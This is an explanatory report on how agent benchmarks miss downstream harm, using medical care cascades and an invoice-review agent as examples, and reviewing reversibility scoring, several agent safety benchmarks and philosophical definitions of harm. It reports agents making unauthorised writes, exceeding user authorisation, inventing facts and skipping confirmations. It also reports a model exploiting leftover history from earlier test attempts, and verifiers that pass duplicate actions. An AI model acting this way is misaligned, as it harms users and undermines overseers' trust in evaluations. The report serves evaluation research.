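# Measuring downstream harm from AI actions that look low-risk in isolation

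## How agents are tested and how medical follow-up chains begin

Downstream harm is harm that an action causes only through the later events it sets off. The action may be permitted and inexpensive, and may change almost nothing at the time. The damage occurs when other people and programs react to it. This matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now use software tools on behalf of companies and private users, while the usual tests of these systems end when the task ends. Doctors encountered the same pattern decades earlier. A doctor orders a routine test, the result looks slightly odd, and further tests follow that leave the patient no healthier and sometimes worse off. Medical researchers have named this pattern and developed ways to estimate how much of the follow-up the first test caused.

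### What a test of an agent records

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as having a language model that reasons and plans, modules that take in information and operate outside tools, and a memory. An operator can filter out a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but no one can stop an agent's email once it has been sent or its payment once it has cleared.

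Agents work in a loop. They act, receive a result, and choose the next action in the light of it. The trajectory is the full record of this loop: every action, and what came back after each. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, write it as

$$\tau = (o_{0:T},\ a_{0:T-1},\ r_{0:T-1})$$

where *o* stands for the observations the agent received, *a* for its actions and *r* for the rewards, meaning any scores that came with them. Qi and colleagues warn that a minor error early in a trajectory can grow into high-impact actions later in it. But the sequence has a last step, *T*. If the agent sends a letter at step *T* − 1 and the recipient acts on it a week later, the recipient's act is in no trajectory.

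Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company, sets out how a typical test runs. The tester prepares a starting state, for instance a mock airline with a database of bookings, and gives the agent a task with stated criteria for success. The agent runs until it finishes or gives up. Because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, the tester repeats the task several times. A verifier, which is a program that checks whether an agent's run counts as a success, then delivers the verdict. (Anthropic's word is "grader", which also covers human judges.)

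Verifiers mostly check the final state the agent produced. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the verifier checks whether the reservation is in the database. Anthropic's sample test for a customer-service agent handling a refund checks that the support ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed. Some verifiers also check the trajectory, for example to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity first. Britain's AI Security Institute increasingly analyses trajectories as well as counting passes, since a bug in the test can make a capable agent look weak. Trajectory analysis gives a much fuller picture of the run, but it doesn't cover what happens after the run ends.

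Several features of a good test keep later consequences out of it. Automated tests run without real users. When a task calls for a conversation, a second language model often plays the customer, and its part ends with the conversation, so nobody at the mock airline questions the refund the next day. Anthropic also advises testers to start every attempt from a clean environment, because leftovers from one attempt can distort the next. Its staff found that the company's model, Claude, gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history left by earlier attempts. Starting clean is sound for measuring skill, but it also erases the kind of lingering change that would keep having effects in a real office.

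Anthropic recommends supplementing automated tests with other methods, such as monitoring an agent in live use and comparing two versions of it on real traffic over days or weeks. These methods can detect some later events, but they mainly track the agent's users, and a person harmed by the agent's action may never have used it.

### A heart tracing before cataract surgery

Cataract surgery is a short, low-risk eye operation, and many patients have an electrocardiogram beforehand, a painless recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Survey Reveals the Hidden Costs of Care Cascades*, a 2019 research brief from Brigham and Women's Hospital, describes what can happen next to a typical patient. The electrocardiogram shows a possible irregularity, so a doctor orders a stress test, which records how the heart copes with exertion. The stress test leads to cardiac catheterisation, in which a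 specialist threads a thin tube through a blood vessel into the heart. The heart turns out to be fine, but the patient has gone through an invasive procedure, with its costs and worry, before having the eye operation.

In The Washington Post's *How one medical checkup can snowball into a 'cascade' of tests* (2020), Ishani Ganguli, a primary care doctor and researcher at Harvard, describes a milder case involving her own patient, whom she calls Lily. Lily was in her eighties and felt well when a clinic gave her an electrocardiogram "just to be safe" before a minor procedure. The result was slightly abnormal, and a blood test then came back borderline. Several phone calls, 14 emails, an office visit and a stress test followed, delaying the procedure. The stress test was completely normal, and Ganguli considers this a relatively good outcome.

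Doctors call such a chain a cascade of care. *Curbing Cascades of Care* (Ganguli, 2022) defines it as a seemingly unstoppable succession of medical services, often started by an unnecessary test or an unexpected result, and driven by the wish to avoid even the slightest risk of missing something deadly. Each step looks like a rational progression from the one before, but the steps together cause harm. The same structure applies in other fields. In general, a cascade is a chain of follow-up events, each prompted by the one before. A responder is a person, organisation, program or other agent that continues the chain by reacting to an action. In the cataract case, the doctor who orders the stress test and the specialist with the catheter are both responders.

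The index action is the single action whose later consequences an investigator wants to measure. The term adapts "index test" from *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020). Choosing the index action takes some judgement. Ganguli describes Rodrigo, a healthy 30-year-old whose doctor heard a faint heart murmur at an annual check-up and ordered an ultrasound of the heart. The ultrasound suggested high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, so Rodrigo saw a cardiologist and went into hospital for a catheter, which showed normal pressures. An investigator could start the chain at the check-up, the stethoscope or the ultrasound, and each choice gives a different chain to measure and a different decision to blame or change. Ganguli notes that Rodrigo could have done without the check-up, and that his doctor, having heard the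 murmur, could have explained that it was almost certainly benign and waited.

Some cascades help the patient. Following up on an abnormal chest X-ray sometimes reveals a cancer early enough to treat, which is why doctors find it hard to stop testing.

### From a name to a count

The term "cascade effect" goes back to Mold and Stein's short 1986 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients*. *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* quotes their definition of a cascade as a process that "once started, proceeds stepwise to its full, seemingly inevitable, conclusion". Deyo reviewed cascade effects in medical technology in 2002, and Ganguli cites both papers for her own definition. More sensitive scanners show more small abnormalities, so they can start more chains.

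Measuring cascades means estimating how often they happen and how much of the care in them would have happened anyway. Older people see heart specialists for many reasons, so a stress test that follows a heart tracing may not have resulted from it. Early studies covered individual tests, and Ganguli cites some from 2014 on the costs that followed scans for low back pain and screening for prostate cancer, and one from 2017 on heart tracings at the annual check-ups of low-risk patients. In June 2019, *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) reported a national study of the follow-up after heart tracings before cataract surgery. It compared patients who had the tracing with patients who had the same operation without it, and attributed only the difference in follow-up to the tracing.

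*Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, October 2019) reported that all but two of 376 American internists had seen a cascade. The doctors answered from memory, and dramatic cases are easier to remember than dull ones, so the survey is better evidence that doctors are familiar with cascades than of how much harm cascades do. The comparison of patients with and without the tracing is better suited to measuring that harm.

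### An agent that reviews invoices

Suppose an ordinary company gives an agent the job of reviewing supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives, the agent compares it with those already on file, then either passes it on or flags it as a suspected duplicate, with a line giving the reason. It cannot pay, reject or delay anything. Its instructions allow it to flag invoices, a flag costs the company nothing, and any clerk in the accounts department can remove one with a click.

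A small cleaning firm bills this company the same amount every month. In March the agent flags the firm's invoice because the sum and wording match February's. The company's payment software holds every flagged invoice until a clerk clears it. The clerk, who has a queue of them, asks the firm for proof that it did the work, and the reply sits in a shared inbox over a long weekend. Meanwhile, a purchasing manager notices the open query and suspends the firm as a supplier, as the company's fraud policy advises. The suspension also stops two other payments to the firm that nobody had questioned. The firm relies on customers' payments to cover wages, so at the end of the month it can't pay its cleaners.

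The flag is the index action here. The responders, none of whom did anything unusual, are the payment software, the clerk, the manager and the owner of the cleaning firm, who has to decide which bills can wait.

In an ordinary test of the same agent, the tester assembles 200 invoices, some of them true duplicates, and a verifier compares the agent's flags with an answer key. The test ends with the last invoice. Anthropic advises including cases where a behaviour should not occur as well as cases where it should. If the tester does this, the set will include some legitimate monthly bills that look alike, and an agent that flags too many invoices will score badly. The test can therefore catch the March mistake, but it records the mistake as one error in 200, the same as a wrong flag that a clerk would have cleared within a minute.

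A correct flag can also do damage. If the cleaning firm's bookkeeper had really sent the February invoice twice, the agent would have been right to flag it, and the verifier would have passed the run with full marks. But the manager might still have suspended the firm, which would have stopped the same two good payments.

### How far the medical comparison goes

A flag, like an odd heart tracing, signals a possible problem without enough evidence to confirm it or rule it out. *When Numbers Lie*, a 2025 case report, describes an error in handling a blood sample that produced a falsely low haemoglobin reading, which looked like serious bleeding. Because of that reading, doctors gave a transfusion and passed a camera into the patient's stomach, where they found nothing. The report concludes that they acted reasonably, given what they knew and the harm a missed bleed could have caused. It recommends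 a system in which laboratories automatically repeat any alarming result that does not fit the patient's condition before anyone acts on it.

Follow-up can also raise new suspicions. *When routine medical tests trigger a cascade of costly, unnecessary care* (Levi, 2022) describes a man who went to a Denver clinic in 2012 with a painful hernia. A routine chest X-ray showed a mass in his lung. A CT scan found the lung clean but showed something in an adrenal gland. A second CT scan cleared him for surgery, six months after he first sought help. Similarly, a clerk who opens a supplier's file because of one flag may find an out-of-date tax form and start following that up.

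The responders have similar reasons for caution. Among the doctors in the 2019 survey who had pursued their latest incidental finding (a result that calls for a decision but is unrelated to the reason for the test), 59% said that it seemed clinically important. Many gave other reasons as well or instead, with 44% following the norms of their practice or community and 31% worried about being sued. An accounts clerk is likewise influenced by habit and by auditors. The company loses money on a double payment but little on a late one, so a hold looks like the safe choice to the clerk.

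The two cases also differ in who bears the harm. The same patient may benefit from a test and be harmed by its cascade of follow-up care, so a doctor can weigh both for one person. When the invoice agent protects the company, the cleaning firm bears the delay.

Agents can also act faster than a clinic and on more cases. Lily's chain went through phone calls and appointments, and someone could have stopped it at any of them, whereas payment software can hold an invoice in seconds. Doctors at a clinic order tracings one patient at a time, and their habits vary, but one agent can review every invoice a company receives and repeat the same mistake on every supplier that bills a fixed monthly fee. Qi and colleagues observe that people increasingly supervise agents only intermittently, so many flags may go out before anyone notices the pattern.

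Human responders often break a chain by ignoring a signal. Levi describes programs that warn doctors who are about to order an unnecessary test, and the co-founder of one company that makes them says the warnings stopped the order only 10% to 13% of the time. But some responders are software, and a payment system with a rule to hold flagged invoices holds all of them. Li and colleagues note that when the next link is another agent, one agent's error can spread through the connected system and do more harm than the first agent could have done alone. However, an evaluator can copy a payment system into a test and see what it does with a flag, which is much harder to do with the clerk, the purchasing manager or the owner of the cleaning firm.

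## What it means for an action to look low-risk in isolation

The flag on the cleaning firm's March invoice looked harmless because the agent's instructions allowed it, it changed a single entry in the company's records, and any clerk could remove it with a click. Someone who calls an action "low-risk" may have only one of these reasons in mind, and the others may not apply.

An action is locally benign if the agent has permission to take it and it does little or no harm by its immediate effects. Permission comes from the instructions of the user or the company. The immediate effects are the changes the action makes by itself, before any person or program reacts. Whether someone can undo the action is a further question. Here is how four actions by an office agent fare on the three tests:

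| Action | Permitted? | Small immediate effect? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag an invoice as a suspected duplicate, as instructed | Yes | Yes | Yes, until somebody acts on it |
| Send a customer the short reply the user asked for | Yes | Yes | No, the customer has it |
| Suspend a supplier, with authority to do so | Yes | No, payments to the supplier stop | Yes, by lifting the suspension |
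| Comment on an internal ticket the user never mentioned | No | Yes | Yes, by deleting the comment |

The flag and the reply are locally benign, although nobody can take the reply back. The suspension is easy to lift, but the supplier goes without money until someone does. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) similarly points out that actions someone can compensate for afterwards may still do serious harm first. The comment breaks a rule but may hurt no one.

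### When an undo works

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes, ranging from tools that only read data to tools whose effects nobody can undo. Under their requirements, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, the party that acted can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

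The hardest requirement for undoing an agent's action is preserving changes that other people have made since. In one experiment, a colleague edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the file from a saved copy brought back the original contents but erased the colleague's work. Similarly, a database can look exactly as it did before the agent acted because the undo also deleted a row that someone else had added in the meantime.

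The same thing limits the undo in the invoice case. The clerk can remove the flag at any time, but if the purchasing manager has already suspended the cleaning firm, the suspension stays in place. Whether the flag is fully reversible therefore depends on what the responders have done since, which nobody can determine from the flag alone. For this reason, the definition of a locally benign action does not require full reversibility. That would require that no one had acted on the change, so every action that starts a cascade would fail the test and there would be nothing left to study. An evaluator can still record whether the agent's own change was reversible when it was made.

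Even the people who design such classes disagree about them. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI's help, agreed with 75, and put 67 tools in a less reversible class. One source of disagreement was how to treat outside observers. Under the scheme's rules, the class depends only on the change itself, not on any notification it happens to send. An invoice flag that emails a clerk would get the same rating as one that emails nobody, even though the email prompts the clerk to act.

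Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turned reversibility into a number. Before an agent acts, their program searches for steps that would reverse the action and scores each from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation that costs a fee scores less, and an action with effects outside the system scores 0. The score of a whole sequence π is that of its weakest step *u*:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

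One irreversible step therefore brings the sequence's score to zero. Kang and colleagues state that the score measures how recoverable an action is, not its overall safety or whether the user authorised it. People also write the underlying rules by hand. A rule-writer who thought of the flag as a mark in a database would score it high, but might not if they knew that the payment software reads it.

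*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's context, which an operator can always roll back, and the outside world, which an operator can restore only in part. For example, if a payment is held because an agent flagged it, erasing the agent's memory of the flag does not release the payment.

### Side effects, combinations and reactions

The term "side effect" is more useful when it covers only changes that the agent itself made and that were not part of its task, though people often use it for any unintended bad result. Suppose the invoice agent could edit supplier records, and it "corrected" the cleaning firm's address while checking the March bill. The new address would be a side effect, but the flag would not, because flagging was the agent's job.

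Other harm comes from steps that are harmless on their own. Suppose an agent is told to remove duplicate files from an invoice archive. It finds two copies of one invoice and deletes the first because the second exists. Later, working from a list it made at the start, it deletes the second because the list still shows the first. Either deletion alone would be fine, but together they destroy the record. Both deletions look like part of the task, and no one outside the run has reacted to anything.

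Downstream harm occurs only when a person or system reacts to an action. In March, the agent made one permitted change, and the harm came from how the payment software, the clerk and the manager responded to it.

It matters whether a harm is a side effect, a harmful combination or downstream harm because each requires different evidence. An evaluator can find a side effect by comparing the agent's changes with those the task called for, and a harmful combination by examining the whole run. Measuring downstream harm requires a record of what the responders did afterwards and an estimate of what they would have done without the action. A single episode can involve more than one of these. For example, an unrequested email is a side effect, and it may lead to downstream harm if the recipient acts on it.

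### Checking that nothing else changed

A correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. In program specification, the first requirement is the postcondition and the second is the frame condition. The postcondition is fairly easy to write, since the task states what should happen. The frame condition is harder because it has to rule out every other change, a difficulty long known in artificial intelligence as the frame problem.

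*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) checks for unintended changes by comparing the whole database before and after a run. Its benchmark has 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each task lists the expected changes and the fields to ignore, such as timestamps. If the agent makes any other addition, deletion or edit, it fails the task and scores zero, however much of the work it completed. Across nine models, overall scores ranged from 38.0 to 88.1 out of 100.

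This is a strict frame condition for stored data, but it can miss downstream harm in two ways. Comparing the data at the start and end doesn't detect anything the agent created and then deleted, even if other software would have reacted to it in between. The copied services also leave out internal effects such as notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues call "irrelevant for evaluation". Leaving them out is reasonable when testing whether an agent can use the services, but in a real office a notification is often how a responder learns that it needs to act.

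Other testers have written narrower frame conditions. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, and its checker requires that a run commit its change exactly once and cause no collateral change. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) audited 34 tools in four agent benchmarks using written contracts that include frame conditions.

Many verifiers in use are looser. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) audited the verifiers of two well-known benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms and place orders in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich edited correct runs by hand to add a specific mistake, then checked whether the verifier detected it. Abrich separately inspected the stored data to establish whether the mistake had taken effect.

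In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send a payment request to each coworker who has not yet paid a share of a work dinner, and the correct run sends three. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two requests and an extra notification. The run still passed. The tests checked which tables had changed and whether older requests were intact, but they matched new requests to the expected ones by recipient without counting them, so the duplicate and the original were treated as the same request. The same thing happened in all three versions of the task and in three versions of a task about queueing songs. Adding one line per task type to count the new records caught all six duplicates and still passed all six correct runs.

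WorkArena checked for unrequested changes but often missed them. A script in the web page sets a marker when the agent alters a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the marker. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs in which an extra field had a new value. When it ran after every entry, it caught extra fields that were filled in first, and extra drop-down menus even when they were filled in last. It still passed all eight runs that ended with an extra text field or an extra link to another record.

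Abrich also planted missing work and wrong values, and both verifiers caught every resulting error. Nine runs passed despite an omission, but they were correct because the form already contained the right value by default. Both verifiers were much better at checking postconditions than frame conditions. Because Abrich chose the edits after reading the verifiers' code, the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make errors that the verifiers miss. In older AppWorld records, 29 of 249 runs that created a payment request repeated the call, but all 29 failed the tests.

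Developers also use these verdicts as rewards in training. Abrich calculates that three published training methods that use AppWorld would give the duplicate request the same full reward as the correct run, so training would neither encourage nor discourage the mistake.

Repairing the verifier reveals the second payment request but not its consequences. The coworker may pay twice, ignore the second request, or complain to whoever organised the dinner. AppWorld doesn't simulate the coworker's response after the run, so the test fails in the same way whether the coworker would have paid the duplicate request or deleted it.

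### Counting writes that nobody authorised

SABench, which *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced in October 2026, examines each change an agent makes during the run. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. For each task the designers list the writes, meaning changes to stored data or messages sent, that the user has authorised. A program then extracts the agent's successful writes from the trajectory and removes the authorised ones:

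$$\mathrm{CD}(\tau) = \mathrm{set}(W(\tau)) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

Here *W*(τ) is the writes in trajectory τ, *A*<sub>explicit</sub> is those the user authorised, and *A*<sub>implicit</sub> is minor bookkeeping, such as marking a message as read after replying to it. The backslash means "except for", so CD, short for collateral damage, is the writes that remain. A separate check tests whether the agent met the user's goal.

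Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2%. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% contained an unauthorised write, and a test that checked only whether the goal was met would have passed them all. The rate of unauthorised writes ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models, and it differed by 16 percentage points between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, which had almost the same success rate.

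The 12.8% figure largely measures how often agents guess what a user means, because much of it comes from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. In one, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one, so any write before a question counts as a violation. Agents committed this violation in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks. On the 156 clear tasks, only 4.1% of the runs that met the goal contained an unauthorised write.

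Agents also overstepped more often when records were linked. The rate was 22.1% when the target belonged to a structure such as a recurring meeting or an email thread, and 21.0% when related records sat in a different tool. It was 9.4% when the target stood alone and 11.0% when the main complication was that people outside the organisation could be reached. The whole difference comes from ambiguous tasks. On clear requests, the published rates and task counts imply unauthorised writes in about 8% of runs with linked records and about 9% of the rest. Links between records seem to have made agents guess more often when a request was unclear.

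What counts as authorised depends partly on policy. Three people judged 106 writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority verdict matched the program's on 72 of the other 78. If only writes visible outside the organisation count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* states that its measure captures "authorization noncompliance, not realized harm". In one example, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software fault, and the company also has an internal ticket about the fault. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and then added a comment to the ticket. Nobody had authorised the comment, so it counts as collateral damage, even though the engineer who owns the ticket might have welcomed it.

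The measure can also miss harm altogether. The invoice agent's instructions allowed it to flag the March bill, so the flag would be in *A*<sub>explicit</sub> and the set of unauthorised writes would be empty. SABench labels a group of tasks "cascade harm", but the label covers extra writes by the agent, such as sending outside partners unrequested invitations after moving a meeting, and not what the partners do in response.

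### Judging a whole trajectory

Some benchmarks test for danger that builds up over a run. They could in principle detect harmful combinations of actions, which a list of authorised writes may miss.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can read a finished trajectory and recognise that it is unsafe. The benchmark has 1,000 synthetic trajectories, averaging about nine turns. After five reviewers checked the labels, 503 were classed as safe and 497 as unsafe. In some trajectories, an early step looks benign but becomes dangerous several turns later, when the agent relies on something that step put in place. Many of the unsafe cases involve an attacker, but the model's task is the same in every case.

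GPT-5.4 did best at separating safe from unsafe trajectories, with an F1 score of 76.7%, which combines the share of unsafe trajectories a model catches with the share of flagged trajectories that are in fact unsafe. It caught 87% of the unsafe trajectories, but nearly a third of those it flagged were safe. It correctly identified the kind of harm, such as financial loss or a breach of privacy, 30.2% of the time, whereas three human annotators averaged 84.7% on a sample of 50.

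In ATBench, annotators record harm as a label for the main consequence that occurs or is clearly intended in the trajectory. A model generates the tool responses, and ATBench simulates nothing after the last step. If an agent posts a false summary to a discussion group, annotators may label the post as damaging public information, but ATBench doesn't simulate anyone in the group reading it.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers failures that occur without an attacker. Its 596 trajectories, 430 risky and 166 safe, start from ordinary requests and tools that have not been tampered with, and average 24 steps. Sixty are reconstructions based on safety audits of office agents at real companies, and the rest are synthetic. The agent causes the failures itself by acting beyond what the user authorised, relying on a tool it cannot use, inventing a fact, skipping a confirmation or losing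 track of what it has done. In one trajectory, a hotel address lookup fails and the agent supplies an address anyway.

In the main comparison, the best model reached an average F1 of about 80 for telling risky trajectories from safe ones. On the much harder task of finding the risky step and naming the exact type of failure, no model in that comparison scored above 37, while people scored 73.

Wang and colleagues also cut each risky trajectory off just after the first risky action, so that the model could not see its consequences. The best F1 score fell to 64, and the general-purpose models tended to label the shortened trajectories safe. The mix of safe and risky cases was different, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Still, we would expect this result if risky actions often look ordinary until later events reveal the problem. HINTBench does not simulate what happens after the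 last step in either version; its judges only read completed records.

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on 570 cases in which agents carry out the tasks themselves. Four of its nine risk types involve users with no bad intentions. In these, the agent may take steps in a dangerous order, follow an instruction too literally, fill in missing details with a wrong assumption, or waste time and money through poor planning. The ordering cases are closest to the archive example above, because whether a step is harmful can depend on what the agent did before it.

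A run counts as safe only if every step meets a criterion written for that case. The agent can meet it by finishing the task with suitable precautions or by stopping to ask. Averaged over the models and the four benign risk types, 28.7% of runs were safe. The rate was also 28.7% for ordering hazards, but only 7.4% when the request left out important details. In one such case, a user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads", charged to "the card we used last time", but the system holds several cards and no list of leads. The tested models, including the best performer, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, have since been replaced by newer ones, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

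The agents in LPS-Bench use mock tools, which return simulated responses. A language model then judges the complete record of each run. It gave the same verdict as two human reviewers in 202 of the 210 runs on which they agreed. This benchmark also stops at the agent's final step, so it doesn't capture later consequences, such as someone arriving at the theatre to find they have the wrong seats.

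The case-specific criteria can account for some later consequences. If the author of an invoice case knew that the payment software holds flagged bills, the criterion could require the agent to check for a monthly contract before flagging a bill. An agent that skipped the check would then fail, even though its flag was permitted and small. But that verdict would depend on the author's forecast of how the software and the clerk behave, just as it would depend on a model's forecast if a model predicted the harm during the run.

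## Harm compared with what

The flag on the March invoice seems harmful because, without it, the company would probably have paid the cleaning firm on time. But "without it" could mean that the agent had passed the invoice on, that the company had switched the agent off, or that a clerk had checked the invoice instead. The outcome for the firm would have been different in each case, so the amount of harm depends on which case the evaluator uses for comparison.

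### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They start from a causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable's value from its causes and from chance. With such a model one can replay an episode with a different action but the same luck. If someone takes action *a* in circumstances *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

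$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here *ā* is a default action, such as giving no treatment, *U* measures how well off the person is, and *y*\* stands for each outcome that might have followed the default. Harm is the probability-weighted average of how much better off the person would have been under these outcomes, counting zero for any that would have left them worse off. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. On average, benefit minus harm equals the action's utility minus the default's, so an action can do a great deal of harm and still have a higher average utility than the default if its benefit is larger.

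Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, whose disease takes its usual course. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. For every 100 patients:

| | Mild treatment | Drastic treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
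| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Of the 20 people the drastic treatment kills, half would have recovered without treatment. The two treatments have equal survival rates, but doctors prefer the mild one for the reason shown in the bottom row.

Invoice review can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 20 of every 100 legitimate bills are paid late when nobody reviews them. One version of the agent doesn't change which bills are late. Another prompts clerks to pay ten of those bills on time but delays ten others that would have been on time. Both versions result in 20 late bills, so they look equal in a count of late payments, although the second has harmed ten suppliers.

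Richens and colleagues make decisions sensitive to harm by multiplying harm by a number λ, the degree of harm aversion, and subtracting the result from utility. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day when λ was 100. A somewhat lower dose than the usual optimum could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. They also proved that, under mild conditions, for any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which pursuing it leads to needless harm, even if the agent retrains in the new environment.

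### A cause and a default

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead defines an action as harmful if it leaves someone below a default level of well-being and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The analyst has to choose and defend the default.

"Caused" has a technical sense here. The ordinary test for whether an action caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Halpern's definition of actual causation allows the same test to be applied while holding some other facts as they actually were, which matters when a second cause would have produced the same outcome in the absence of the first.

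In a companion paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measured the amount. If *o* is the actual outcome, *o*′ the outcome the alternative would have caused and *d* the default utility, the harm is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\bigr)$$

and one takes the largest value over the available alternatives. In their example, a restaurant customer owes $100 and custom calls for a $20 tip, but the customer has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The harm to the waiter is $4, because the customer could not have left the other $15.

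Under this definition, the mild treatment harms 16 of every 100 patients and the drastic one harms 20. All 20 deaths under the drastic treatment count, even those of patients the disease would have killed, because the treatment killed them. The mild treatment kills nobody, but 20 of its patients die of the disease. The drastic treatment would have saved 16 of them, so choosing the mild one caused those 16 deaths. This calculation takes a cure as the default and assumes that the two treatments work independently of each other.

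Beckers and colleagues object to taking "no treatment" as the default, because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody. They argue that withholding treatment would rank above the drastic treatment. That follows if the aim is only to minimise harm, but Richens and colleagues subtract harm, weighted by λ, from utility. With survival worth 1, the drastic treatment scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the drastic treatment is better when λ is below 3. The objection is a good reason to report benefit alongside harm.

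### A harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose the flag puts the cleaning firm's invoice on hold on Monday, but the payment software would have held it on Tuesday because the firm's tax form had expired. The simple counterfactual account implies that the flag did no harm, since the firm would have gone unpaid either way. Philosophers call this preemption and consider it a serious problem for the account. If a thief steals your golf clubs a moment before another thief would have, the first thief has surely harmed you, even though you would have lost the clubs anyway.

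The causal definition holds fixed the fact that the tax check never stopped this invoice, because the flag had already stopped it. With that fact fixed, removing the flag gets the firm paid, so the flag caused the harm. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by measuring harm along selected causal paths. In their example of a thief who takes $1 and thereby prevents a theft of $2, they leave out the path by which the first theft prevents the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose the answer. Richens and colleagues reply that some freedom is unavoidable, and they compare the thief with a bystander who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief did harm and the shooter did not.

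Which comparison to use depends on the evaluator's purpose. Someone deciding whether to change the agent needs the simple comparison, because removing the flag would not have got the firm paid on Monday or Tuesday. Someone handling the firm's complaint may want to know what actually stopped the payment. The simple comparison can also mislead badly when two agents each flag the same invoice. Removing either flag alone changes nothing, so neither appears harmful, and the evaluator has to remove both to see that they caused the delay.

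### A failure to help

Someone considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs and decides against it. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would call this harm. Richens and colleagues explain this by treating not giving the clubs as the default action, while Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at that of a person without them. If the friend had paid for the clubs in a shop, the default would change, and withholding them would count as harm. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip has a stronger claim to have been harmed in the United States than in countries where nobody expects one.

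So neither definition separates harm from a failure to help until someone has decided what the affected party could expect from the agent. The company bought the invoice agent to catch duplicates, so a missed duplicate harms the company. If the agent doesn't remind a supplier to claim a discount, it has only failed to help, because the supplier had no right to expect a reminder. A later section covers the evidence on medical AI, much of which concerns errors of omission.

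The judgment of harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Its makers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so it swerves into a fence and injures its passenger, Bob. If the only other option was to hit the stationary car, Bob would have been hurt worse. Under their definition the swerve still harmed him, but it did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was no better. Bob says the car should have alerted him. If it could have done so and that would have worked, the swerve strictly harmed him. Similarly, an invoice agent may do strict harm if it flags an invoice when it could have looked for a monthly contract first, and an evaluator who considers only "flag" and "pass" will miss that harm.

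### Harm to one and benefit to another

If the bookkeeper at the cleaning firm really had sent the February invoice twice, the flag would have saved the company money and the suspension would have cost the firm its other payments. Subtracting the firm's loss from the company's gain hides that they fell on different parties. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that could kill one healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. Adding up utilities favours the killing. If the default is that everybody stays in their present state of health, the killing harms one person and refraining harms none. This result also depends on the choice of default, since refraining would be harmful if the default were that the five patients recover.

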